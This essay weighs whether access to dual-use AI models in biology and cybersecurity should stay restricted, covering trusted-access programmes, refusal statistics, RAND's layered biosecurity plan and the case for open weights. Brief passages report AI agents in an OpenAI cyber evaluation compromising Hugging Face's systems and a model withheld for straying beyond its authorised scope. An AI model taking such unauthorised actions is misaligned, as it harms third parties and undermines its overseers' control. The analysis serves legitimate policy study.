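# Whether access to dual-use AI models should stay restricted as biosecurity and cyber defences improve

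## Which AI models are restricted, and which defences matter

The most capable AI models can help with serious work in biology and computer security, and much of that work could be used for attack as easily as for defence. Their developers, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore limit who may use a model or one of its capabilities. These access restrictions range from refusals and identity checks to withholding the model altogether. Other people are strengthening defences that don't depend on the models. Companies that make custom DNA check their orders, and software makers try to fix flaws faster.

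If the physical and digital world becomes harder to attack, some people would still restrict who can use capable AI models, some would release the models widely, and others would restrict them only for a time. Much of their disagreement is about matters of fact, namely how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, how well defences outside the model work, and how soon a freely downloadable model catches up with a restricted one.

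A dual-use capability is a model's ability to do something that can be used for both protection and harm. In biology, the usual example is virus research. A model that helps a virologist work out which changes let a virus spread more easily also helps her choose vaccine targets and watch for dangerous variants, but the same knowledge would help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

The equivalent in security is the search for software flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a case from that summer. The company's researchers used GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a model trained for security work, to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They found two previously unknown flaws, which an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. An attacker running the same search would have found the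 same flaws and kept them secret. Because the technical work is identical in both cases, developers try to screen users as well as questions.

### Degrees of access

Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. An open-weight model has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Closed models vary a lot in how restricted they are, and as more people gain access, the developer is less able to monitor use, change the model or withdraw it.

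While a model is unreleased, its developer can log everything it does and can retrain or delete it without consulting customers. OpenAI kept Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, unreleased over the summer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access, encrypted weights and extra monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes severe cyber harm caused by malicious people using a model from harm caused by a model taking actions that nobody authorised. The second kind can happen even when a model is used only inside the company. Agents running an OpenAI cyber evaluation had already compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Limits on who may use a model do little to prevent unauthorised actions, and the dispute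 over lifting those limits is mostly about misuse.

A developer can also give selected partners access to the model. The developer can still monitor their use, adjust the model and end a partner's access, but it depends on the partners to protect their accounts and whatever the model finds. A government may influence the choice. OpenAI first released GPT‑5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to, and it told the government who they were. This was a staged release, in which a developer gives a model first to selected defenders or testers and later to everyone.

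Trusted-access programmes are more open, since users can apply. Those who pass vetting get capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. For approved defensive work, Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the company's general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for cybersecurity. OpenAI controls access through identity verification, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations, and it requires individual members to use hardware security keys from 1 September 2026.

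The Blue and Red tiers are further apart than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with the usual outer filters and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes those filters. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95.0%. Nearly all the blocking of these requests therefore came from refusals trained into the general model.

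Anthropic has separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, and it can monitor some of these users more closely than others. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring, but some security customers with existing zero-retention agreements may keep those agreements until a substitute system is ready.

With a public service, the developer knows much less about its users and relies on safeguards, which are measures in or around a model that block or detect harmful use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications using the company's public model automatically pass flagged security questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. OpenAI combines trained refusals with automatic classifiers and later detection of abuse, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers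 higher-risk. In OpenAI's tests on a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. The other safeguards would have to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse, about one in twelve. OpenAI also acknowledges that its checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

A developer can still change or withdraw a model that it offers as a public service. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards after launch to reduce false alarms. It also suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a period. It suspended Mythos 5 because of US export controls, which the government later lifted.

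Publishing the weights ends that control, and it is the only level of access that a developer cannot reverse. People run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see their requests, and anyone with the skill can retrain it to stop refusing. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it, and the old copies keep working.

### The restricted models of 2026

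The main cases of 2026 fall on this scale as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners |
| 16 April | GPT‑Rosalind | Trusted access |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Public service with refusals |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners |
| 10 August | GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | Trusted access (Daybreak Red) |
| 3 September | GPT‑6 Astra | Public service, with the strongest cyber functions for a few testers |
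| Late September | GPT‑6.1 Astra | Unreleased |
| By mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Public service with refusals |
| By mid-November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Trusted access |
| 17 November | GPT‑6.2 Astra | Public service, with separate vetting for cyber functions |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. According to Quartz (2026), the company claimed that the model could, on its own, find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic gave access to members of *Project Glasswing*, its scheme to secure critical software, to give defenders what it called a "head start". The scheme's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic later extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Nine days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced a similar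 restriction for GPT‑Rosalind, its model for life-science research.

In June Anthropic released two versions of one model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that both share the same base model, but Fable 5 has conservative safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 drops them in areas such as cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguard sufficient for a model of this class. The June release gave the public the model's general ability, while access to its full security functions remained limited to the partners.

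The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, is split the same way, and both models have the same price. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. The restriction seems to hinder that kind of research very little, though a scientist who asks about pathogens every day would presumably notice it far more.

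Vetted security teams can now also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on two ordinary Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Access to Mythos has loosened too. In June it was limited to a list of partners, but organisations can now apply to join an access programme.

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in a different way. On 1 September it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker has not yet fixed) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI released the model anyway two days later, having concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the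 risk of severe harm.

OpenAI then ran two staged releases in parallel. The general model went first to organisations in Daybreak, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The advanced security functions went first to a small group of "alpha testers", and OpenAI planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue afterwards. At launch the public version would review code for security problems but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in vetted access as well as a safety one. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of its models for defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

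OpenAI never released the next version, GPT‑6.1 Astra. It held the model back in late September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, which is a problem of unauthorised action more than misuse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT‑6.2 Astra as a model for demanding professional and scientific projects.

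Ordinary subscribers and developers can use GPT‑6.2 Astra, but its security functions remain restricted. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*, a trade-press summary of OpenAI's announcement, reports that the model is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry. It adds that the safeguards block certain high-risk security requests and that OpenAI plans to support approved defensive research through Daybreak. OpenAI told The Guardian that access to the cyber functions requires separate vetting, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays the newspaper's report.

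By the end of November, both companies were selling their strongest released models to the public while reserving particular functions for people they had vetted. Lifting restrictions now would mostly mean opening those functions to everyone or publishing the weights. These decisions are very different because a company can later close a function it has opened on its own service, but it can't recall published weights.

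### Defences outside the models

An attacker needs more than advice from a model. Someone planning a biological attack must still obtain genetic material and turn it into a working agent. A cyber attacker must find a vulnerable system, get in, and do the damage before being stopped. The outside defences act at these later steps, and they work the same way whether the attacker's knowledge came from a restricted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

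Synthesis screening applies when someone first needs physical material for a plan. Before filling an order for custom DNA or RNA, the supplier checks the sequence and the customer. Controls on laboratory supplies apply at the production stage and cover the equipment, materials and outside services a person needs to make an agent from the DNA or RNA.

In computer security, patching is meant to close flaws before a break-in. The maker of a program issues a fix, but each organisation has to install it to be protected. DNA screening places the burden on suppliers instead, and one supplier that refuses a dangerous order protects everybody from that order. AI has also added to the work of patching. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching the many flaws that Mythos-class models can find.

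Detection and recovery apply once an attacker is inside. Defenders try to notice the intrusion, cut off the affected machines and restore them from backups while keeping essential services running. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to prepare for all of this after government tests of GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards off. Its advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, includes dealing with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and taking offline any old system that its owner cannot patch or monitor properly. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of the advice was new. In his view, the protective tools and standards already exist, but organisations now need to put them in place more urgently.

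## The case for keeping restrictions in place

People who want to keep model restrictions also want better DNA screening and faster patching. They see these as additions to the limits on who can use a model, and no reason to drop them. This camp includes the developers that run the restrictions, biosecurity researchers at organisations such as RAND, a US think tank, and advocates such as the Center for AI Safety. They disagree about a good deal, but their case comes down to four arguments:

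1. Any safeguard can fail, and an attacker has to get past every one that is in place. Removing one therefore makes an attack more likely to succeed than it would otherwise be, even if another has improved.
2. An attacker needs only one gap, while a defender has to close them all. A tool that finds gaps therefore favours the attacker until the defender has closed nearly all of them.
3. Societies usually learn to manage a technology by correcting mistakes, but the worst biological attack could kill tens of millions of people the first time. Restrictions therefore have to come before proof of harm.
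4. A developer that restricts a model can release it later, but a developer that publishes the weights can't recall them. While the risk is uncertain, developers should therefore keep the option of changing their minds.

### RAND's four lines of defence

Defence in depth means using several safeguards at once, so that one can catch what another misses. RAND (2026) published a defence-in-depth plan for biology in August. Its researchers, led by Steph Guerra, traced the path from a first idea to a finished weapon and chose nine measures that would hinder an attacker. In a RAND interview, Guerra grouped the strategy into four lines of defence.

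| Line of defence | Measures | Attackers it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Three, including managed access to sensitive AI systems and safeguards for open models | Individuals with little expertise or money |
| Materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Individuals with little expertise or money |
| Detection | Two: real-time monitoring of model use, and sharing of warning signs | Groups able to get round the first two lines |
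| Response and attribution | Three: early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid outbreak response | States and well-funded groups, by deterring them |

Restricting model access works mainly as a first line of defence, before an attacker has ordered anything. It also helps detection, because a developer can monitor only the models it runs itself. Publishing the weights would remove both the access control and a source of warnings.

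An attacker may spread the work across several AI models, DNA suppliers and materials vendors. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that each company would see something ambiguous, and that the pattern would appear only when somebody combined their records. No single organisation can build a system for combining them.

RAND doesn't expect model restrictions to stop everyone. Guerra says they might stop a lone actor but won't slow a sophisticated state programme. Anthropic's experience supports her. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a threat assessment in which the company reported disrupting five cases of possible weapons-related use. Anthropic linked such research to state actors who "routinely evade our access controls", and concluded that it needs to check accounts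 and institutions and retain enough data to spot misuse. Although a critic could conclude that the controls fail against the most capable users, Anthropic did find these people, which it couldn't have done if they had been running the model on their own machines.

### When layers multiply

Even closely guarded programmes fail. A Hoover Institution report on biosecurity describes a woman who died of smallpox after the virus apparently travelled from a laboratory through an air duct. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons facility and killed 66 people. In 1966 the US military accidentally dropped four hydrogen bombs in Spain. These were accidents, whereas an attacker would be trying to defeat the precautions.

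Suppose an attacker has to get past model restrictions, DNA screening and detection. If the three fail independently, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of the chances of getting past each one.

| Situation | Gets past model restrictions | Gets past DNA screening | Gets past detection | Gets past all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Screening improves | 50% | 5% | 20% | 0.5% |
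| Screening improves and model restrictions end | 100% | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Screening improves, then one AI advance weakens all three | 80% | 20% | 40% | 6.4% |

Better screening halves the overall chance that an attempt succeeds, from 1% to 0.5%, but ending the model restrictions doubles it back to 1%. Someone who found the original 1% acceptable might accept that in exchange for wider access. Supporters of restrictions respond that the number of people able to try is also growing, so the same 1% would apply to more attempts. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes AI as widening the field of potential attackers, from individuals to state-backed groups.

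The multiplication is valid only if getting past one safeguard doesn't change the chance of getting past the next. That may well be false, because the few people who can defeat DNA screening may be the same skilled people who can get round a model's refusals and avoid detection. If the 5% who beat the improved screening could also beat the other two safeguards, 5% of attackers would succeed instead of 0.5%. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in both cases, so planners who relied only on those tests could underestimate attackers' success by a factor of ten.

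An AI advance could also weaken several safeguards at once, as in the last row of the table. No single safeguard in that row becomes more than four times as easy to pass, but the overall chance rises almost thirteenfold, from 0.5% to 6.4%.

In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra says AI might help a person overcome technical obstacles, get past controls on materials, or design an agent that doesn't exist in nature. Each would weaken a different defence, and one system might do all three. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biology tools across a whole project, from planning to laboratory automation.

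According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, adversaries can already design threats to evade disease surveillance and defeat stockpiled treatments. Guerra was more cautious, telling Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

If one model could weaken several defences, restricting that model would protect all of them. This is a better reason for keeping restrictions than multiplying the odds of getting past each defence, because it holds even when the defences aren't independent. But for the same reason, adding more layers of defence doesn't guarantee safety. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical choke points, and warns that future biological design tools could help people evade existing safeguards.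 Planners therefore need some defences that a more capable model would leave mostly intact, such as checking that a customer ordering DNA really works at a laboratory, which doesn't depend on recognising the DNA sequence.

### The attacker's single gap

The argument about gaps is compatible with the argument about layers. An attacker has to defeat every safeguard, but each one has many possible ways through. One DNA supplier that doesn't check its orders is enough to get an attacker past screening, though not past detection. One unpatched machine may be enough to let a hacker into a company's network.

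Research on computer networks, described in The Debrief, found that attack generally costs less than defence, and that the most efficient way to defend a network was to reduce the number of ways in, ideally to one. In biology, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a commentary on offence and defence in the field, access to resources is the only area that still favours defenders, and that advantage may not last as the technology spreads.

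The attacker's advantage isn't permanent. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In each model, when spending is low, more investment by both sides favours the attacker, who finds the points that the defender has covered thinly. Once spending is high enough, further investment favours the defender.

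The argument that defences are incomplete supports restrictions only while large gaps remain. In software, those gaps may eventually close, since a program has a limited number of serious flaws and its maker can fix them. The gaps in biological defences look harder to close. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on countering catastrophic biological risk, uses the history of the Soviet weapons programme to argue that a creative adversary has too many options for defenders to prepare for each one.

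### Harms too large to learn from

RAND designed its strategy for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. That pandemic has caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, so the strategy covers events that would kill roughly 70 million people or more. Guerra points out that a natural pandemic has already been this large. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in less than two years.

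In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that having the skills to use a bioweapon doesn't necessarily make someone want to. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

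The case for restrictions depends on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. If an attack that kills 70 million people had a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the average would be 70,000 deaths a year. But nobody has good evidence for that probability or any other, and the same calculation could justify almost any restriction if its supporters ignored the harm to medicine. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told the Financial Times that improvements in health will bring the possibility of misuse with them (report carried in the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*).

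Better evidence will be hard to get. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, which tests models for AI companies, said in the same report that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect. To detect one in biology, developers would typically need slow and expensive laboratory experiments. Guerra added that nobody can test the whole process, because that would require someone to build a weapon.

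This makes the argument much stronger for biology than for computer security, where developers can rehearse an attack in a simulated network and owners can often restore what they lose. It also creates a difficulty for supporters of restrictions, because if nobody can run the decisive test, developers would have to rely on indirect evidence to decide when to lift them.

Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, expects "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio", and possibly a serious incident, within a year. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, says scientists haven't agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology, but he considers them and policymakers unprepared. He fears that a single mistake could destroy public trust in science for years. RAND argues for acting early because some of its measures will take years to build, so a government that waited for undeniable proof would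 have to face the threat without them.

### Releases that nobody can undo

Guerra calls open-weight models a central part of the AI ecosystem because they support open research and let people run models without relying on a company. But her team found that removing the models' built-in refusals was cheap and easy. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist tampering, though she isn't sure they will ever succeed.

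The argument from irreversibility is that a company can release a restricted model once it learns the model is harmless, but cannot recall a published model that proves dangerous. Waiting is therefore valuable while people are still learning about the risk, even if release later turns out to be fine.

Waiting also causes harm that nobody can reverse. A patient who dies before a delayed treatment arrives doesn't benefit when the restriction ends, and a hospital can't undo a break-in that a better security tool would have prevented. Restriction is the better choice only if a wrongly published model could do much more damage than the delay. That is plausible for a pandemic, but far less obvious for most software flaws.

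The irreversibility argument also applies only weakly when a company opens a function on its own service, because the company can close it again, though users keep whatever the model produced in the meantime. Someone who relies on this argument alone could therefore oppose publishing a model's weights and still support much wider access to closed models.

### Whether the information is already public

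Critics object that restrictions hide knowledge anyone can find. Ben Stewart notes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that the smallpox genome is freely available online, although the only known samples of the virus are in two secure facilities. If even that genome is public, a chatbot's refusal to discuss a virus would seem to protect very little.

Supporters of restrictions usually argue that facts are only part of what an attacker lacks. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* locates the danger in AI making planning, troubleshooting and coordination faster and cheaper for people who couldn't easily do them before. It also acknowledges that no public evidence shows an AI agent starting a bioweapons project on its own or making a pathogen. According to Enikos, a Greek news site relaying a New York Times analysis, the Stanford synthetic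 biologist Drew Endy thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that models built specially for biology could change that.

The objection holds against a filter that blocks textbook facts, but not if a model gives substantial practical help. Trials have tried to measure that help, with mixed results so far. Stewart himself takes the public genome as a reason for stronger screening, because stopping an attacker from obtaining the DNA matters more if they can already read the sequence.

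Others who take the threat seriously also give model access a lower priority. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written by someone who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, rejects both the prediction of an unstoppable supervirus and the claim that AI adds nothing. It would put the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses first. *The Four Pillars* favours general defences that would work against any pathogen, including ones nobody has thought of.

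### Who decides who is trusted

Someone who accepts the arguments so far may still not want Anthropic or OpenAI to choose which scientists get the best tools. Both companies sell vetted access, so they profit from the rules they write. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tougher regulation in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion doesn't apply to RAND in the same way. RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026) states that the think tank started the research itself and paid for it from its investment fund and unrestricted gifts.

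Some supporters of restrictions want governments to have more power. Amodei proposes that government be legally able to block dangerous deployments after mandatory testing. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national-security risks. At the time, American developers consulted federal officials only voluntarily.

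These proposals mostly concern whether a company may release a model. Even with a government veto over releases, developers could still have to decide which individuals may use a model. Amodei has suggested that developers rely on pharmaceutical firms' existing procedures for handling dangerous materials. They would then not have to judge every scientist themselves, though this would presumably suit a large drug company better than a small university laboratory.

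Guerra wants "managed access and not blanket prohibitions". She wants the system to define precisely who is a legitimate user, and she wants scientists to help design it. She points to human genome data, which researchers can already obtain under rules that protect privacy and security.

Governments might make a bad decision if it were left to them. In his June essay, Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, but he also warns that a technology's effects may become clear only when they are hard to manage. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by governments, developers and distributors could contribute to an attack.

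Companies and governments also hold different parts of the evidence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) explains that developers need threat information from the government to build useful safeguards, while federal agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand what those models can do. RAND found that several of its nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

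## The case for wide and open release

People who favour wide release of capable models disagree about what to open and why. Accelerationists oppose nearly anything that slows technical progress. Advocates of open models want developers to publish the weights. Many security practitioners would accept closed models if every defender could use the models' full abilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will help some attackers, but they would put most of the effort into stopping attacks rather than restricting models. Many people in all these groups also worry about the power that restrictions give to whoever runs them.

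### Progress as protection

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as an online movement in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had put money and people into preventing AI catastrophes. Accelerationists think technology solves more problems than it creates, so slowing it down leaves people in more danger.

The best-known statement of this outlook is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023 by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He claimed that more technology can solve any material problem, even one that technology caused, and cited vaccines as the answer to pandemics. If slowing AI delays a cure, he considered the resulting deaths a form of murder. On this view, restrictions also harm people, but this harm is overlooked because nobody can identify the victims.

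The long-run record of technology is good, but it doesn't show that protection arrives before the danger. Smallpox killed people for centuries before anyone had a vaccine. A model could make a virus easier to design this year but a vaccine against it easier to design only five years from now, and the years between would be dangerous.

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups in *The Little Tech Agenda*. Andreessen now has a good deal of influence over that policy. A Polish profile, Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), reports that he sits on the president's science and technology council and that the New York Times ranks his firm and its founders as the largest disclosed donors of the US election cycle, at over $115 million. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, doubts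 Andreessen's concern for small companies because Andreessen has been on Meta's board for years.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, wants the courts to discipline AI companies through product liability, instead of a system of government approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. A company could then release or restrict its models as it chose, but would pay for the harm they caused. Sacks considers developers responsible for making their technology safe, though he thinks fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

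Legal liability works for a cyberattack on a bank, where a court can add up the losses. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter companies too little in the case that supporters of restrictions fear most.

### Publishing the weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026. He argues that if only one person had an AI far better than any human at computer security, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had the same AI, he says, people would use it to strengthen every system, making them all safer than they are today. He says open-source software, whose code anyone can read, has proved more secure because more people look for flaws and users can easily upgrade.

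This thought experiment compares one owner with billions of owners. Trusted access falls between the two, and Zuckerberg would need to show that universal access works better than trusted access. His most relevant evidence is Hugging Face, which he says relied on widely available open models to patch its systems after the July break-in. ORF Middle East, a think tank, points out that developers have approved only a few hundred organisations for the most capable American models, and that nobody drawing up a list can predict whom attackers will target next. A victim that isn't on the list can start using an open model immediately.

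Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is more concerned with access to knowledge. He compared the US government's June ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). In a United Nations speech summarised by Belshaw (2026), LeCun called open models essential for preserving the world's languages and cultures. He also promoted Project Tapestry, a joint effort to train a global open model while participants keep control of their own data.

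A book can describe a technique, but a model may also carry it out or correct the reader's mistakes. LeCun would answer that people exaggerate the danger. How well the comparison between models and books holds depends on how much practical help models actually give.

Meta has been less consistent about openness than the August essay suggests. In Meta's 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, Meta cited safety when it declined to publish the weights of its Muse Spark model earlier in 2026. Alongside the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough for a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2.

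Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, also suggests a commercial motive. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness would set the company apart. Zuckerberg's argument may still be right, but Meta decides model by model whether to release openly. He has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for each release.

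### Equipping the defenders

Security practitioners have the narrower aim of getting the best tools to the people who protect computer systems. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, gives a detailed version of their case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (1 July 2026).

He starts from the fact that a new ability to find flaws helps both sides, so its effect on safety depends on who adopts it, how, and how fast. He thinks defenders have several advantages. They greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software and networks under attack, so they can check a program with AI before they release it.

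The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, illustrates the last point with a bank and an attacker that have the same model. The bank can run the model on its own source code, which the attacker usually can't see. The bank can also permanently remove a flaw that the attacker could only exploit.

Defenders benefit from their numbers only if they act on what they find. Saxe's own list of urgent repairs includes administrator pages exposed to the internet, accounts without a second login check, and outdated software with known flaws. Organisations have known how to fix these for years, which suggests that many need time and staff more than a better model. Saxe would presumably answer that AI can do some of the work.

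He also argues that defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already get into any organisation they want, as companies find out when they pay testers to try, so AI can't make these attackers much more successful. Defenders are losing, so they have every reason to adopt AI quickly.

This is plausible for the best attackers, but less skilled ones have much more room to improve. Jaya Baloo, security chief at Aisle, which sells help with fixing software flaws, also opposes the restrictions. But when asked for the best argument in their favour in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she pointed to less skilled attackers. A capable model makes years of expertise available through an easy interface, so more people could carry out sophisticated attacks.

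Saxe also argues that restricting closed models doesn't deprive attackers of much. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can remove the models' refusals and train them further for hacking. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a closed service where a dedicated team can watch and block them. Some do use closed services, though, including the state actors who evaded Anthropic's access controls.

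R Street supports Saxe's point about open models with a test by Aisle. Mythos Preview had found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and Aisle gave the relevant code to eight open-weight models. All eight detected the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (small pieces of text). But Aisle had already picked out the code. An attacker starting from nothing would have to search the entire operating system, which is much harder.

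R Street also cites CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce real software vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6, a public model, scored 66.6%, and Mythos Preview, a restricted one, scored 83.1%. The public model was clearly capable, but it failed about twice as often.

If attackers have good alternatives and defenders wait for permission, restrictions mainly hinder defenders. Baloo thinks small organisations suffer most, because they can't make up for a missing tool by hiring experts. She compares the restrictions to US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she says mostly delayed defenders.

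SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) describes US export controls on encryption. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, would have had to register as an arms dealer to publish his encryption program online. He sued, a judge ruled that code was speech, and in 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list. The case shows how export controls can burden legitimate users, but it's less useful for judging the danger of releasing dual-use AI models, because encryption software doesn't find ways into other people's computers.

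Saxe would make advanced security functions widely available in closed models "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response". Developers would largely stop deciding in advance who gets access, but they could still ban an account used in an attack. Zuckerberg's plans are hard to reconcile with such monitoring, since he promises a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information.

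Saxe's argument for publishing the weights of more American models is mostly about the risk of depending on China. He asks readers to imagine that Chinese-controlled models do 80% of the AI work in liberal democracies and run commands on those countries' servers. He concedes that stronger American open models would also help attackers who work out of sight. He considers dependence on China a far greater risk, though he doesn't estimate the size of either.

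He also thinks that stopping the spread of these capabilities would need a level of cooperation that the United States and China haven't managed on Taiwan or climate change. Three weeks later, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that both governments had signalled plans to limit open-weight models. Washington wanted to protect investment in American AI, and Beijing was considering export restrictions. Each could therefore limit new releases for its own reasons, without an agreement, but neither could recall the copies people already had.

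Saxe also argued that no crisis had happened. In July he could cite threat reports from several AI companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in which AI mostly improved existing methods such as reconnaissance and deception. That evidence soon became outdated. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later that month. In October, thezvi's *AI #191* described what was probably the worst day in the history of cybersecurity, when news of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used across the web, leaked a day before the fix was due. The leak alone would explain the emergency, so the episode isn't evidence that AI caused it, but it does show how little time defenders may have.

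### Stopping harm downstream

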